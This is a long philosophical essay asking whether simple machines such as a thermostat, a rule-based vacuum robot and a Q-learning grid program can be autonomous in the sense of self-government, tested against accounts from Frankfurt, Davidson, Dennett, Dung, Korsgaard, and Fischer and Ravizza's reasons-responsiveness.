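# Can Simple Machines Be Autonomous in the Philosophical Sense?

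## What does "autonomous" mean, and which machines count as simple?

Autonomy means self-government, from the Greek words for "self" and "law". A region that claims autonomy denies outsiders the authority to rule it, and a person who claims it says much the same about her own life. Philosophers who write about personal autonomy also worry about threats from inside. When someone acts from an addiction she wishes she did not have, or on convictions that a captor drilled into her, something other than the person seems to determine what she does, even though nobody is physically forcing her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers agree about these standard examples far more than about what has gone wrong in them. An agent is autonomous in this sense when the agent itself, and not something alien to it, determines what it does.

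Engineers use a weaker standard and call a machine autonomous if it works without an operator, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. It is much less clear whether such a machine could also govern itself. Small machines are useful for studying this question because one can list everything inside them and check each philosophical test against that list.

### Working alone and choosing goals

In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, Haselager (2005) distinguished two meanings of "autonomy". Roboticists came to mean the independent performance of tasks, while philosophers meant the capacity to choose one's own goals. He thought this difference ruled out a straightforward debate between them. A roboticist who reports a more autonomous machine and a philosopher who denies that any machine is autonomous may agree on all the facts. As common ground, Haselager proposed asking what makes a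 goal the system's own, and he looked for the answer in the body and its continuing effort to keep itself stable. This question is separate from whether the system chose the goal, since people don't choose to be hungry, yet the goal of eating is still their own.

Operational autonomy, as we can call the engineers' sense, means working without continuous human control. Current official definitions mostly stay close to this. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission's non-binding commentary on the EU's AI Act, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". A system can meet this low standard even if a person types in every input by hand, provided that nobody controls or exactly specifies the output.

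AI companies use the word in a similar way. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its AI models, treats autonomy as roughly the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. The researchers had one of those models, Claude, rate close to a million individual actions for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated checks on whether a computer system was still healthy averaged 8.0, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6. Neither task takes much thought, but both score high because nobody is giving instructions at the time. A thermostat would presumably score high too.

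People grant operational autonomy to a machine and can take it back. Anthropic treats it as a feature of a deployment that depends partly on how closely the user supervises. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as a design decision that developers can vary while the agent's capabilities stay the same, and the glossary entry in the Council of Europe's *AI Systems* describes it as something humans delegate to the machine. Adding a confirmation button lowers a machine's operational autonomy without changing its goals.

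*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international ISO/IEC standard, gives a prominent technical definition that is stricter. A system that functions without human intervention is only "automated". To be "autonomous", it must be able to change its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the German research institute bidt, compares this with several other definitions that conflict with it. In the definition from the US standards agency NIST, for example, a human operator or another system assigns the goals.

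I do not think the ISO definition of "autonomous" captures the philosophers' sense, although it sounds similar, and a small example is enough to show this.

 

One extra line of code could make a thermostat pick a new target temperature at random every midnight. The thermostat would then change its goal without anyone's help, but it would seem no closer to governing itself. So if choosing goals is to count towards autonomy, it must involve more than changing them from within.

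In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, Tollon adopts a similar distinction from Johnson and Noorman, between an engineering sense of autonomy and a moral sense, the capacity to choose freely how one acts. He is wary of using the moral sense in debates about machines, since that would first require settling whether human beings have free will. Self-government is somewhat narrower, since a person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong. A machine could therefore in principle be autonomous and still be a poor candidate for blame. But Tollon's worry still partly applies, because one of the main accounts of self-government is also a position on free will.

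### Four families of account, and Kant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sorts accounts of autonomy into four overlapping families. On coherence accounts, an agent governs herself when she endorses the motive she acts on, that is, when it fits her own point of view. Philosophers differ over what makes up that point of view. Frankfurt looked to desires about which desire should move one to act, Watson to judgments about what is worth doing, and Bratman to longer-term plans. These accounts face two problems. On a strict version, an addict who cannot resist the drug is autonomous as long as she doesn't object to her addiction. The accounts also imply that people who act against their plans and better judgment are not autonomous, yet these people still seem to be running their own lives, even if they run them badly.

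On some accounts, including Fischer and Ravizza's, self-government requires responsiveness to reasons, because someone who is out of touch with the reasons for and against what she is doing may not be in a position to authorise it. These are normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not the agent notices them. Othello is a difficult case for this view. Perhaps he was too jealous to take in any evidence that Desdemona was faithful, but the killing was still his own act, and his jealousy does not obviously make it anyone else's.

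Responsiveness to reasoning is a different requirement from responsiveness to reasons. It requires that an agent can assess her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and adjust them accordingly, even if those beliefs are false. Christman and Mele defended accounts of this kind, which fit the intuition that if a person's education left her unable to question her own attitudes, her "programmers" would be governing her. A machine could have programmers in the literal sense. It is hard to say which influences spoil a person's reasoning, since all reasoning is open to some influence.

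Incompatibilists hold that an influence undermines a person's autonomy if it belongs to a chain of causes that fully determines what she does and that she never controlled. On this view, determinism would take away everyone's autonomy, and mind control is only a more obvious case. Critics reply that removing the determination adds no control, because if nothing earlier settles a person's attitude, it is hard to see how she settles it. Incompatibilism offers the quickest argument that a deterministic machine is not autonomous. But the same argument applies to a human being whose choices have determining causes, so it cannot by itself identify something that people have and machines lack.

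In an older sense, which goes back to Immanuel Kant and follows the word's literal Greek meaning, an autonomous being gives itself the law it acts on. Kant also required that this law be one that could hold for every rational being. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, describes autonomous beings in the strict sense as able to prescribe the rules that govern their actions, whereas automata follow movements that someone outside has programmed. She doubts that the boundary is sharp. Learning algorithms run fairly independently of their programmers, and she finds them more autonomous than a coffee machine.

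### Does the past matter?

Two agents can be alike in every present respect but have different histories. A structural condition on autonomy concerns only how the agent is organised now, while a historical condition concerns how it came to have its present attitudes. Strict coherence accounts contain only structural conditions, so on these accounts the origin of an agent's higher-order attitudes does not affect whether it is autonomous.

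Brainwashing is the main reason to add a historical condition. A manipulator might implant both a motive and the victim's endorsement of it, and might even make her endorsements respond well to reasons, so that her motives and endorsements are now as well organised as anyone's. Philosophers who deny that she governs herself have to consider how she came to have them. They then need a way to distinguish the processes that preserve autonomy from those that destroy it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this is difficult to do without relying on the idea of autonomy they set out to explain.

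### What "simple" means

A simple machine here is an artificial system whose rules, stored values and goals can be written out in full on a page or two. Such a machine can still behave in varied ways. A few lines of code, for example, can print the digits of pi for as long as the computer lasts. An electronic lock that accepts any of a million randomly chosen codes only ever opens or stays shut, but it is not simple, because its full description has to list all million codes.

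The difference matters because people who deny that simple machines are autonomous may be objecting to their limited behaviour or to their short descriptions. A richer environment might answer the objection that a machine always does the same few things, but more varied behaviour won't answer the objection that it contains only ten rules. A machine with a short description can also be unpredictable, although bidt associates autonomous systems with tasks so complex that developers cannot program every response explicitly or always predict what the system will do. The path of a vacuum robot with ten rules depends on every chair leg in the room, and the easiest way to find out where it will be in ten minutes may be to let it run.

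### Three machines

The thermostat turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. In between, it keeps its last state. At 20 °C, then, the heating may be on or off, depending on the one value the machine stores, "on" or "off", which shows whether the room was last below 19 °C or above 21 °C.

The vacuum robot runs through ten rules from the top, many times a second, and carries out the first one that applies:

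1. If the wheels hang free, stop the motors.
2. If on the dock with less than a full battery, stay and charge.
3. If on the dock with a full battery, back out.
4. If there is no floor ahead, reverse and turn around.
5. If the bumper touches something, reverse and turn 60 degrees to the right.
6. If the battery is at 20% or below, head for the dock.
7. If the dust bin is full, stop and light the lamp.
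8. If the dirt sensor fires, circle for five seconds.
9. If there is a wall close by on the right, follow it.
10. Otherwise, drive straight ahead.

The robot keeps no map and no record of where it has been. The order of its rules determines which one it follows, as priorities would in a person, so when its battery is low it drives past dirt on its way to the dock.

The grid learner is a program that moves around a board of 4 by 4 squares. It can go up, down, left or right, and it stores one number for each move on each square, 64 in all. Each number starts at zero and is an estimate of the reward that will follow from making that move on that square, with later rewards counting for less. The designer set the reward at 10 for reaching the top right-hand corner, which ends the run, and at −1 for every other move. Nine times out of ten the program makes the move with the highest number, and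 otherwise it picks a move at random.

After each move it corrects one number by a rule called Q-learning:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the stored number for move a on square s, r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number stored for the square where the program lands. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the stored number, and the discount γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the program stands four moves from the goal. The stored number for "up" is 2, and going up brings the program one square closer. It receives −1, and the best number on the new square is 6. The reward plus the discounted best number is −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, which is 2.4 more than the stored 2. The program adds half the difference, replacing 2 with 3.2, and leaves the other 63 numbers unchanged. Over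 enough runs, the number for "up" settles at 4.58.

All three machines have operational autonomy. The thermostat and the vacuum robot are still not AI systems as the European Commission understands the term, because they only execute rules written by people. The grid learner is harder to classify, because the Commission counts reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) as an AI technique but excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical learning rule can achieve.

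The grid learner also illustrates how a machine's past could matter to whether it is autonomous. Suppose it has run a few thousand times, and a technician copies its 64 numbers into a new machine with the same program. The two machines are now organised in exactly the same way. If autonomy depends only on structure, either both are autonomous or neither is. If it also depends on history, the two could differ, because the first machine arrived at its numbers through its own trials and the second did not. Even so, the designer wrote the reward and the update rule into both.

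## Can a simple machine act for reasons of its own?

When the copied grid learner goes up, there is a good reason for the move, because the goal is in that direction. This doesn't show that the learner goes up for that reason.

People can stand in different relations to the same reason. Suppose a fire breaks out in an office building. Anna knows nothing about the fire but happens to leave for lunch, so her behaviour accords with a reason to leave. Ben hears the alarm and walks out automatically, as he learned to do in twenty drills. A state of his that represents the danger causes him to leave, although he never considers whether the danger justifies leaving. Carla hears the alarm and leaves because she thinks the fire justifies leaving. The fire is her motivating reason, the consideration in light of which she acts. Much of the dispute about machines depends on whether Ben has a motivating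 reason too.

The thermostat does better than Anna, because a sensor state that varies with the temperature causes it to turn the heating on in a cold room. But the reason for heating a room is that it is cold and somebody minds the cold. The thermostat registers only the cold, and heats an empty house too. Similarly, the vacuum robot's sensor registers that there is no floor ahead, but nothing in the robot represents falling or damage. The sensor can also be wrong. If a black rug absorbs its infrared light, the robot backs away as if from a staircase. That looks like a false representation, although it is presumably false because of the designer's purpose in fitting the sensor.

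Both relations occur in the grid learner. It picks one move in ten at random from four options, so about one move in forty is the best move by luck. The other times it makes the best move, the stored number causes it. An observer could not tell the two cases apart. None of the three machines resembles Carla, because nothing in their descriptions concerns whether anything justifies a move.

### The right kind of cause

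Donald Davidson gave the standard account of acting for a reason in a 1963 essay. The agent must have a pro-attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of some kind and believe that this action is of that kind. The pro-attitude and the belief must also cause the action. A man may want to annoy his neighbour and believe that his drumming does so, yet drum only because he has a concert on Friday. He has two reasons to drum, but on Davidson's view he acts only on the second, because only that one causes him to drum.

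Davidson later saw that being caused by a belief and a desire was not enough to make a movement something a person does for a reason. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused this, but he did not drop the man for a reason. The belief and desire have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

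In a simple machine, the causal path to an action can be spelled out. When its battery falls to 20%, the vacuum robot reads the level, applies its sixth rule and steers to the dock. If the weak battery instead slowed the left wheel, the robot might drift in a curve and happen to roll onto the dock. The low charge would cause the robot's arrival in both cases, but only in the first would it do so through the reading and the rule. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make causal traceability one of three criteria for agency, and simple machines probably meet it more easily than people do. The other two criteria are harder for such machines to meet, because they require action to be grounded in beliefs and desires and to follow coherently from a model of the world.

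If simple machines fail Davidson's test, they fail because they have no beliefs or desires. Davidson would have said they have neither, since he thought only creatures with language could have beliefs.

### Does a thermostat believe anything?

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs and goals even to a thermostat. His thermostat has three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and one goal, that the room should be all right. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he thought ascribing them was useful because such a simple case makes it clear what ascribing a belief involves.

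Some current definitions are just as generous. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts any representation of how things are as a belief, and any representation of a state to bring about, or ranking of such states, as a desire. It uses these definitions to argue that many AI systems are agents. A sensor reading and two stored temperatures seem to fit them quite well.

Daniel Dennett offered a test of when such descriptions are appropriate. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to predict what it will do by assuming that it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports that philosophers like Dennett avoid attributing beliefs and desires to almost everything by requiring that the description explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

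The thermostat from the previous section does badly on this test. At 20 °C its heating may be on or off, and we can tell which from the two temperatures and the stored value, but not from the belief that the room is all right. The trained grid learner does better, because "it wants to reach the top right-hand corner and knows the way" replaces 64 numbers and predicts most of its moves from any square. *Can AI systems have free will?* treats this kind of usefulness as good evidence of real agency, which is a weaker claim than saying that agency is nothing more than this usefulness. Dennett thought that if a thermostat were gradually made more complicated, there would be no magic moment at which it began to represent the world.

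Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom would object that a machine that responds better to a stimulus is still only responding. Brandom pointed out that iron responds reliably to damp air by rusting, yet we don't credit it with beliefs about the weather. Something that only responds lacks a place in what Sellars called the "space of reasons". Lo Presti (2020), in *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, gives the example of someone who asserts that it is raining in Rio. If she acknowledges no reason for saying so, such as being there or having heard a forecast, she does not count as believing it. She need not know everything her claim commits her to, but she must be able to keep track of some of it.

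The thermostat's "too cold" state closes a switch and does nothing else. A slightly longer program could also go from "too cold" to "not too hot", and from "too cold after two hours of heating" to "a window is open or the boiler has failed". If the only problem were that the thermostat draws no inferences, a dozen lines of code would partly fix it. This leaves open how wide a range of reasons an agent must be able to handle.

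But the objection also has a social part, which adding code does not answer. On this view, to believe something is to take responsibility for it among others who can ask for reasons, so belief requires at least two parties. Nobody asks a thermostat to justify itself, and if it malfunctions, the residents check the wiring or replace it.

Lo Presti stresses that this standard does not limit belief to humans, since dolphins or Martians could in principle meet it, but it is still very demanding. It implies that two people could have exactly similar brain processes and only one of them believe that it is raining, because only she can give reasons. It also seems to rule out that a dog digs because it believes a bone is there. Anyone who finds that implausible will want a test that includes dogs but still excludes iron.

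### What the thermostat lacks

Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, reports two well-known definitions of an autonomous agent from computer science, both of which include the thermostat. One of them, by Franklin and Graesser, requires a system to sense its environment and act on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, which excludes a payroll program.

Most recent accounts exclude the thermostat, though they disagree about why. Ferreira (2026) sets the most elaborate condition in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical framework for AI assistants that reports no experiments. Ferreira requires an agent to have five elements and finds that the thermostat entirely lacks one, "significance appraisal". To appraise a situation, a system must apply something it has retained to the present input and weigh how much the situation matters. An ordinary thermostat compares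 the temperature with a setpoint and does neither.

It is doubtful whether this condition draws the line in the right place. The thermostat described earlier arguably meets the first half, because at 20 °C its behaviour depends on a value it has stored. It fails the second half, since it responds to 18 °C exactly as it does to 5 °C. But many modern thermostats seem to meet both halves, because they use a short formula based on how far the temperature is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Ferreira could reply that the size of an error differs from its significance, but the condition would then need an account of significance.

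Other authors look for the ability to consider alternatives. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) say an agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the best one. They class the thermostat and the basic robot vacuum as "simple reflex agents", which apply fixed rules to whatever they currently sense. They chose this concept of agency because they wanted to know whether a purely quantum system could deliberate the way people do, and they do not claim it is the only correct one.

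*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) similarly requires an agent to be able to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) denies that the thermostat has any internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives, though it relies partly on what most people would say about thermostats. This condition is harder for a thermostat to meet than Ferreira's, because a better heating formula still produces one output for each input and never compares that output with another.

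### Does the grid learner do better?

Fred Dretske, another philosopher of mind, excluded the thermostat because it does not learn. He held that a system acts only if it has learned to respond to an internal state, and learned to do so partly because that state goes together with a feature of the environment. A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system registers red. An engineer built the thermostat's connection between cold and heating. Dennett asked why learning should matter if design or evolution can produce the same connection, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, concedes that the requirement still needs a fuller defence. One possible defence is that an agent should be somewhat independent of what its designer knew.

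Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement but thinks too many systems meet it. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned to respond to pictures of pandas with "panda", but it pursues no goal. During training, each picture came with the correct label, and AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next. Butlin therefore requires the learning to be sensitive to instrumental value. It must use information about how outputs change later inputs and be aimed at improving results over a whole episode.

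The grid learner meets this requirement, and Q-learning is one of Butlin's own examples. Reaching the goal raises the number for the final move. On later runs, that higher number raises the number for the move before it, and so on back along the path. The program ends up making moves that immediately lose it a point, because such moves have led to the goal. The vacuum robot also benefits later from returning to its dock, but the designer, not the robot, worked out that charging helps. For Butlin, a robot programmed with the best route through a maze is not an agent either, even if a learner would take the same route.

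He offers this as an account of minimal agency, and it leaves open whether a minimal agent acts for reasons. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, separates the two by treating agency as a profile with five dimensions. Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, means that a system seeks out certain states in many situations, so that it is useful to ascribe goals to it. What he calls autonomy is operational autonomy plus, at higher levels, learning. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Planning requires at least a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, and intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Applied to the three machines, his definitions give roughly these results:

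| Dimension | Thermostat | Vacuum robot | Grid learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Autonomy | Starts itself, learns nothing | Starts itself, learns nothing | Learns its 64 numbers |
| Efficacy | Heats a real room | Cleans a real floor | Low, acts on a virtual board |
| Planning | None | None | Minimal |
| Intentionality | None | None | None |

The grid learner is only minimally goal-directed because of how it stores what it has learned. Its number for "up", 4.58, combines how far away the goal is with how much the goal is worth. If someone changes the reward at the corner from 10 to −10 after training, the program heads for the corner as before. With a learning rate of 0.5, its first arrival lowers the number for the last move from 10 to 0, but the earlier moves keep their old numbers for the time being. Dung calls this kind of control habitual.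 Psychologists test animals in a similar way, by spoiling a reward and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

Another program could learn where each of the 64 moves leads and, separately, what each of the 16 squares is worth, then look a few moves ahead before choosing. If its value for the corner changed to −10, this map learner would turn away at once. It would also meet the three conditions of Adlam and colleagues on its small board. Its description would still fit on a page or two, so a simple machine can compare the consequences of its actions.

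According to Dung, Butlin argues in a later article that systems like the map learner act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung replies that this is only a more advanced form of goal-directedness. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain also computes the outcomes of possible movements, but she can't experience these computations or reflect on them. If computing outcomes were enough, these computations would also count as her acting for reasons.

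Dung therefore requires beliefs in a fuller sense, along with the ability to reflect on one's reasons. For him, a belief must be separable from what the system wants and open to correction by new evidence, and the map learner's entries meet both conditions. But a system with beliefs must also be able to group new information about the same kind of situation. The map learner treats its squares as 16 unrelated items, so it cannot use what it finds at one wall to predict what it will find at another. More code could help with that. Reflection is harder to add, and it makes the question of whose reasons these are more pressing.

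### What makes a reason one's own?

When people call a reason the agent's own, they sometimes mean that it originates in the agent. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) comes close to this view. On its account, things can be up to an agent, and what the agent does must relate to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. A single-celled organism keeps itself going, but it reacts to light as its whole species does. The grid learner's preference for "up" comes from its own trials, although the designer supplied the reward it learned from. The copied machine has had no trials of its own, and would have to run for a while before its preferences reflected anything that had happened to it.

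A reason may become an agent's own when the agent accepts it. This is a more promising test than the reason's origin, which the earlier examples of hunger and the thermostat with random targets suggest is probably the wrong thing to ask for. Suppose a user can send the vacuum robot new rules. A short routine checks each rule against a stored standard, for example that a rule must never keep a robot with a low battery away from its dock, and saves only the rules that pass. This is acceptance of a kind, since the robot could have rejected the rule. But the robot checks only whether the rule is compatible with the standard. If the new rule is to start in the kitchen because the kitchen is dirtiest, the robot doesn't consider whether dirt is a reason to start there. It never accepted the standard, either. A similar question arises for Frankfurt's idea that people accept their motives through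 desires about their desires, since those further desires might also need to be accepted.

A third possibility is that an agent makes a reason its own by giving it authority, and not just influence, over later decisions. If a memory fault changed one of the grid learner's numbers from 4.58 to 9, the new number would influence its moves just as a learned one does, and nothing in the program would treat it as a mistake until further trials had lowered it. By contrast, when someone has decided to stop smoking, the decision is supposed to settle what she does the next time a friend offers her a cigarette, so if she takes it, she has broken her own rule.

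The vacuum robot's low-battery rule always overrides its dirt rule, but the designer set that priority. Ferreira goes further and classes a thermostat's setpoint as a minimal "mandate", a record of what a person has authorised and can revoke. On this view, the authority belongs to the householder.

A simple machine could still have something like authority of its own. Suppose the vacuum robot records where its brush jams. After three jams on the hall rug, it adopts the rule "keep off the hall rug" and stores the jams as the grounds for the rule. The rule overrides the cleaning rules, and the robot turns back whenever it drifts onto the rug. Every month it makes five trial crossings, and if all five go well it deletes the rule. The instructions for all this would fit on a page. The rule comes from the robot's own experience, governs its later decisions and lasts only as long as its grounds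 do.

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, would still object that the rug robot doesn't evaluate its reasons. It stores jams as the grounds for a rule but never assesses whether they are good grounds. Korsgaard holds that a person can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. The impulse becomes a reason only if they conclude that it does, so accepting a reason and giving it authority are the same step. As Dung puts the requirement, the agent has to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them as a result.

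A designer could give the robot a nightly review that deletes every rule with fewer than three recorded incidents behind it. This would be one more fixed response to an input, so Brandom's objection would apply to it just as it applied to the thermostat. Even a very short program can contain and inspect its complete code, but the robot could not assess whether three is the right threshold unless the designer added a further test for that. People also stop questioning their standards at some point, though they can usually start questioning one when a friend objects to it. It is not obvious whether this is a difference in kind or whether a machine would only need a great deal more code to do the same.

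Korsgaard's demand has to be for the capacity to reflect, since people can act for reasons without reflecting each time, as when a driver brakes for a child. Dung argues that beliefs and reflection together are enough for acting for reasons, but leaves open whether a system could come to own its reasons in some less sophisticated way. If the capacity is what matters, Ben may have left the burning building for a reason of his own after all, because he could have stopped to ask whether the alarm was worth obeying, whereas the rug robot cannot question its response to the rug.

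## Can a simple machine respond to reasons well enough?

Korsgaard asks whether an agent can reflect on its reasons, not how many reasons it can take into account. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a standard that addresses the second question and does not mention reflection. They ask how an agent's behaviour would change if the reasons changed. We can work this out for a simple machine from its rules, if we set aside whether registering a reason amounts to recognising it.

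### Changing the reasons

Fischer and Ravizza asked what kind of control makes someone morally responsible. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer 2010) illustrates their answer with a driver who turns right. Unknown to him, a fault in the steering would have sent the car right even if he had tried to turn left. He could not have made the car go left, but he still guided it to the right. If a sneeze had made him jerk the wheel, he would not have been guiding the car. Fischer thinks responsibility requires only this "guidance control", and that people can have it even if natural laws determine everything they do. On this view, being deterministic does not by itself prevent a machine from having guidance control.

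To find out whether an agent has guidance control, we hold fixed the mechanism that produced her action. "Mechanism" means roughly the way the action came about, such as ordinary deliberation or a surgeon stimulating her brain. We then imagine situations in which she has sufficient reason to do something else, and ask whether she would recognise that reason (receptivity) and then choose and act on it (reactivity).

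A mechanism is strongly responsive if the agent would recognise and act on a sufficient reason in every such situation. Blame does not require that much. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong, feels no overwhelming urge to do it, and steals anyway. He did not act on a sufficient reason, but he is surely responsible.

A mechanism is weakly responsive if, in at least one situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason and act on it. This standard is too lenient. A shoplifter might be unable to resist stealing except when a teenager in the café next door is reading a particular novel, which he would treat as a reason to stop. He would be weakly responsive, but we would still hesitate to hold him responsible.

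Moderate responsiveness, which Fischer and Ravizza settled on, demands more receptivity than reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain receptivity with the example of a woman who buys a concert ticket for $50. Suppose she would have recognized that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. Unless she has some explanation for this, her grasp of the price as a reason is too odd for her to be responsible. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require a pattern of recognition that an outsider who knows the agent's values and beliefs could understand. They imagine the outsider interviewing the agent about real and hypothetical cases. The pattern must also have some basis in reality, and some of the reasons must be moral ones. Without the moral requirement, a clever animal could pass the test, as could a man who recognized no one's interests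 but his own, and neither is a good candidate for blame.

Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism to react to a reason in only one possible situation, because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. On their view, the weak-willed shoplifter could have acted on his reason not to steal, because he would have acted on some other reason, such as a policeman at the door.

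### Ten reasons to stop

Suppose the vacuum robot is driving straight across a living room under its tenth rule. The table lists ten reasons for it to stop, one at a time. Turning back and leaving for the dock count as stopping, because both interrupt what the robot was doing.

| Reason to stop | What the robot registers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has picked it up | Wheels hanging free | Stops its motors |
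| There is a stair edge ahead | No floor ahead | Reverses and turns around |
| A chair is in the way | Contact with the bumper | Reverses and turns right |
| The battery is low | Charge at 20% or below | Heads for the dock |
| The dust bin is full | Full bin | Stops and lights the lamp |
| The skirting board has wet paint on it | A wall close by on the right | Follows the wall |
| An earring is lying on the carpet | Dirt | Circles over it |
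| A child is asleep next door | Nothing | Drives on |
| The owner promised the neighbours quiet after ten | Nothing | Drives on |
| The floor is already clean | Nothing | Drives on |

The robot registers five of the ten reasons and acts on all five. With the paint and the earring, it registers something, but its response makes matters worse.

The robot is weakly responsive, since its response to the stair edge is enough to meet that standard. The thermostat is also weakly responsive, because it turns the heating off when the room gets too warm. Neither the robot nor any person is strongly responsive.

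Whether the robot is moderately responsive takes longer to settle. It meets the requirement for reactivity, though simple machines also give us grounds to doubt that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that an agent who can act on one reason can act on any. If someone deletes the word "stop" from the seventh rule, the robot lights its lamp when the bin is full and keeps driving, but it still backs away from stairs. It can then act on one reason it registers and not on another. Perhaps some people are like this too. Fischer says he could give up the claim without losing his main conclusions. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, mention Michael McKenna's proposal that an agent must react in more than one situation, and the robot would meet that requirement too.

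The robot does better on receptivity than one might expect. It heads for the dock at 20% charge and at every lower reading, so it has no gap like the ticket buyer's. A careless programmer could easily create one by writing "equal to 20%" instead of "at 20% or below", which would make the robot go home at 20% but carry on cleaning at 19%. The five reasons it registers also follow a pattern, since each gets in the way of its driving or cleaning, and an interviewer who had noticed this could predict most of its answers. But Fischer and Ravizza also want the agent to see why one reason is stronger than another. The robot's rules come in an order, but nothing in the robot represents why stairs come before the battery.

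The moral clause decides the matter, because the sleeping child and the promise are moral reasons and the robot registers neither. Being picked up is arguably a moral reason to stop, since there may be fingers near the brush, and Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, allows that an agent can respond to a moral reason without having any concepts for it. But he also says that a moral agent must respond to moral reasons as a general class, and that a very limited set of them is not enough. He suggests the range of a typical human being as a measure, and the robot falls far short of it.

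This failure probably doesn't count against the robot's autonomy. Fischer and Ravizza included moral reasons because they were explaining moral responsibility, which requires more of an agent than self-government does. Without the moral clause, the robot still has to respond to a wide enough range of other reasons. Its score of five out of ten depends on which ten reasons we pick. If we added a hundred more from ordinary household life, such as a guest on the phone or a jigsaw puzzle on the floor, the robot would miss nearly all of them.

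The grid learner raises a different problem, because it is not obvious what to hold fixed as its mechanism. After the reward in the corner turns negative, the trained program keeps heading there for a while. If its mechanism is only the current stored numbers, it cannot respond to this reason at all. If the mechanism also includes the rule that updates them, it can respond, though slowly. Fischer relies on intuition to judge when a mechanism is the same, but he says only that we have such intuitions about clear cases, and this case is not clear.

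### Making the mechanism one's own

Fischer does not think that responsiveness to reasons is enough for responsibility, because somebody could secretly stimulate a person's brain so that she responded to reasons perfectly well. He therefore adds that the mechanism must be the agent's own, and it becomes her own when her view of herself leads her to take responsibility for acting from it. According to the 1998 book, she must see that her choices have effects in the world and accept that she is a fair target for reactions such as gratitude and resentment when she acts from the mechanism. She must also base this view of herself on evidence, which a child usually gets from how her parents respond to what she does.

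A designed agent could meet this condition in principle. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer accepts that someone could be responsible even if another being intentionally determined what he would do, as long as the being intervened only at the start of his life. Fischer uses ownership to explain why a person is not responsible while somebody is directly manipulating him.

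The map learner from the last section records where each of its moves leads, which is at least a start on seeing that its choices have effects. It is harder to see how a machine could regard itself as a fair target. Suppose the vacuum robot has a complaint button and stays on its dock for an hour after anyone presses it. It then adjusts to complaints, but only in the way it adjusts to a low battery. One more line of code could make it ignore complaints that arrive while it is on the dock, since it cannot have caused the trouble from there. The robot would then screen out some unfair complaints, but it would have no way to judge whether it could have known that the child was asleep. And it was the designer who decided that the remaining complaints were fair. Fischer insists that the agent must actually have these beliefs about itself, not just say the right things.

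The evidence is also a problem, because hardly anyone resents a vacuum robot for long. A machine that formed an accurate view of itself from how people treat it would probably conclude that it is not a fair target for resentment. Parents praise and scold a small child before she is fully responsible, which helps her become responsible. A family could treat its robot the same way, but that would achieve nothing unless the robot could learn the right lesson.

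I don't put much weight on this failure. Someone persuaded by philosophy that nobody deserves blame would no longer see herself as a fair target for it, but it would be strange if she lost control of her actions as a result. Fischer acknowledges that many philosophers dislike the subjective part of his account, and says he could drop it if he had to. An agent's views about blame seem even less important if the question is only whether it governs itself.

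### Reasons a machine can give

We can also find out what an agent responds to by asking it. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, counts behaviour as autonomous action if we can explain it both by its physical causes and by reasons that we can sensibly attribute to the agent. We can explain a mosquito's bite or a hiccup only by chemistry and biology, but a person who holds her breath to stop the hiccups also has a reason for doing so.

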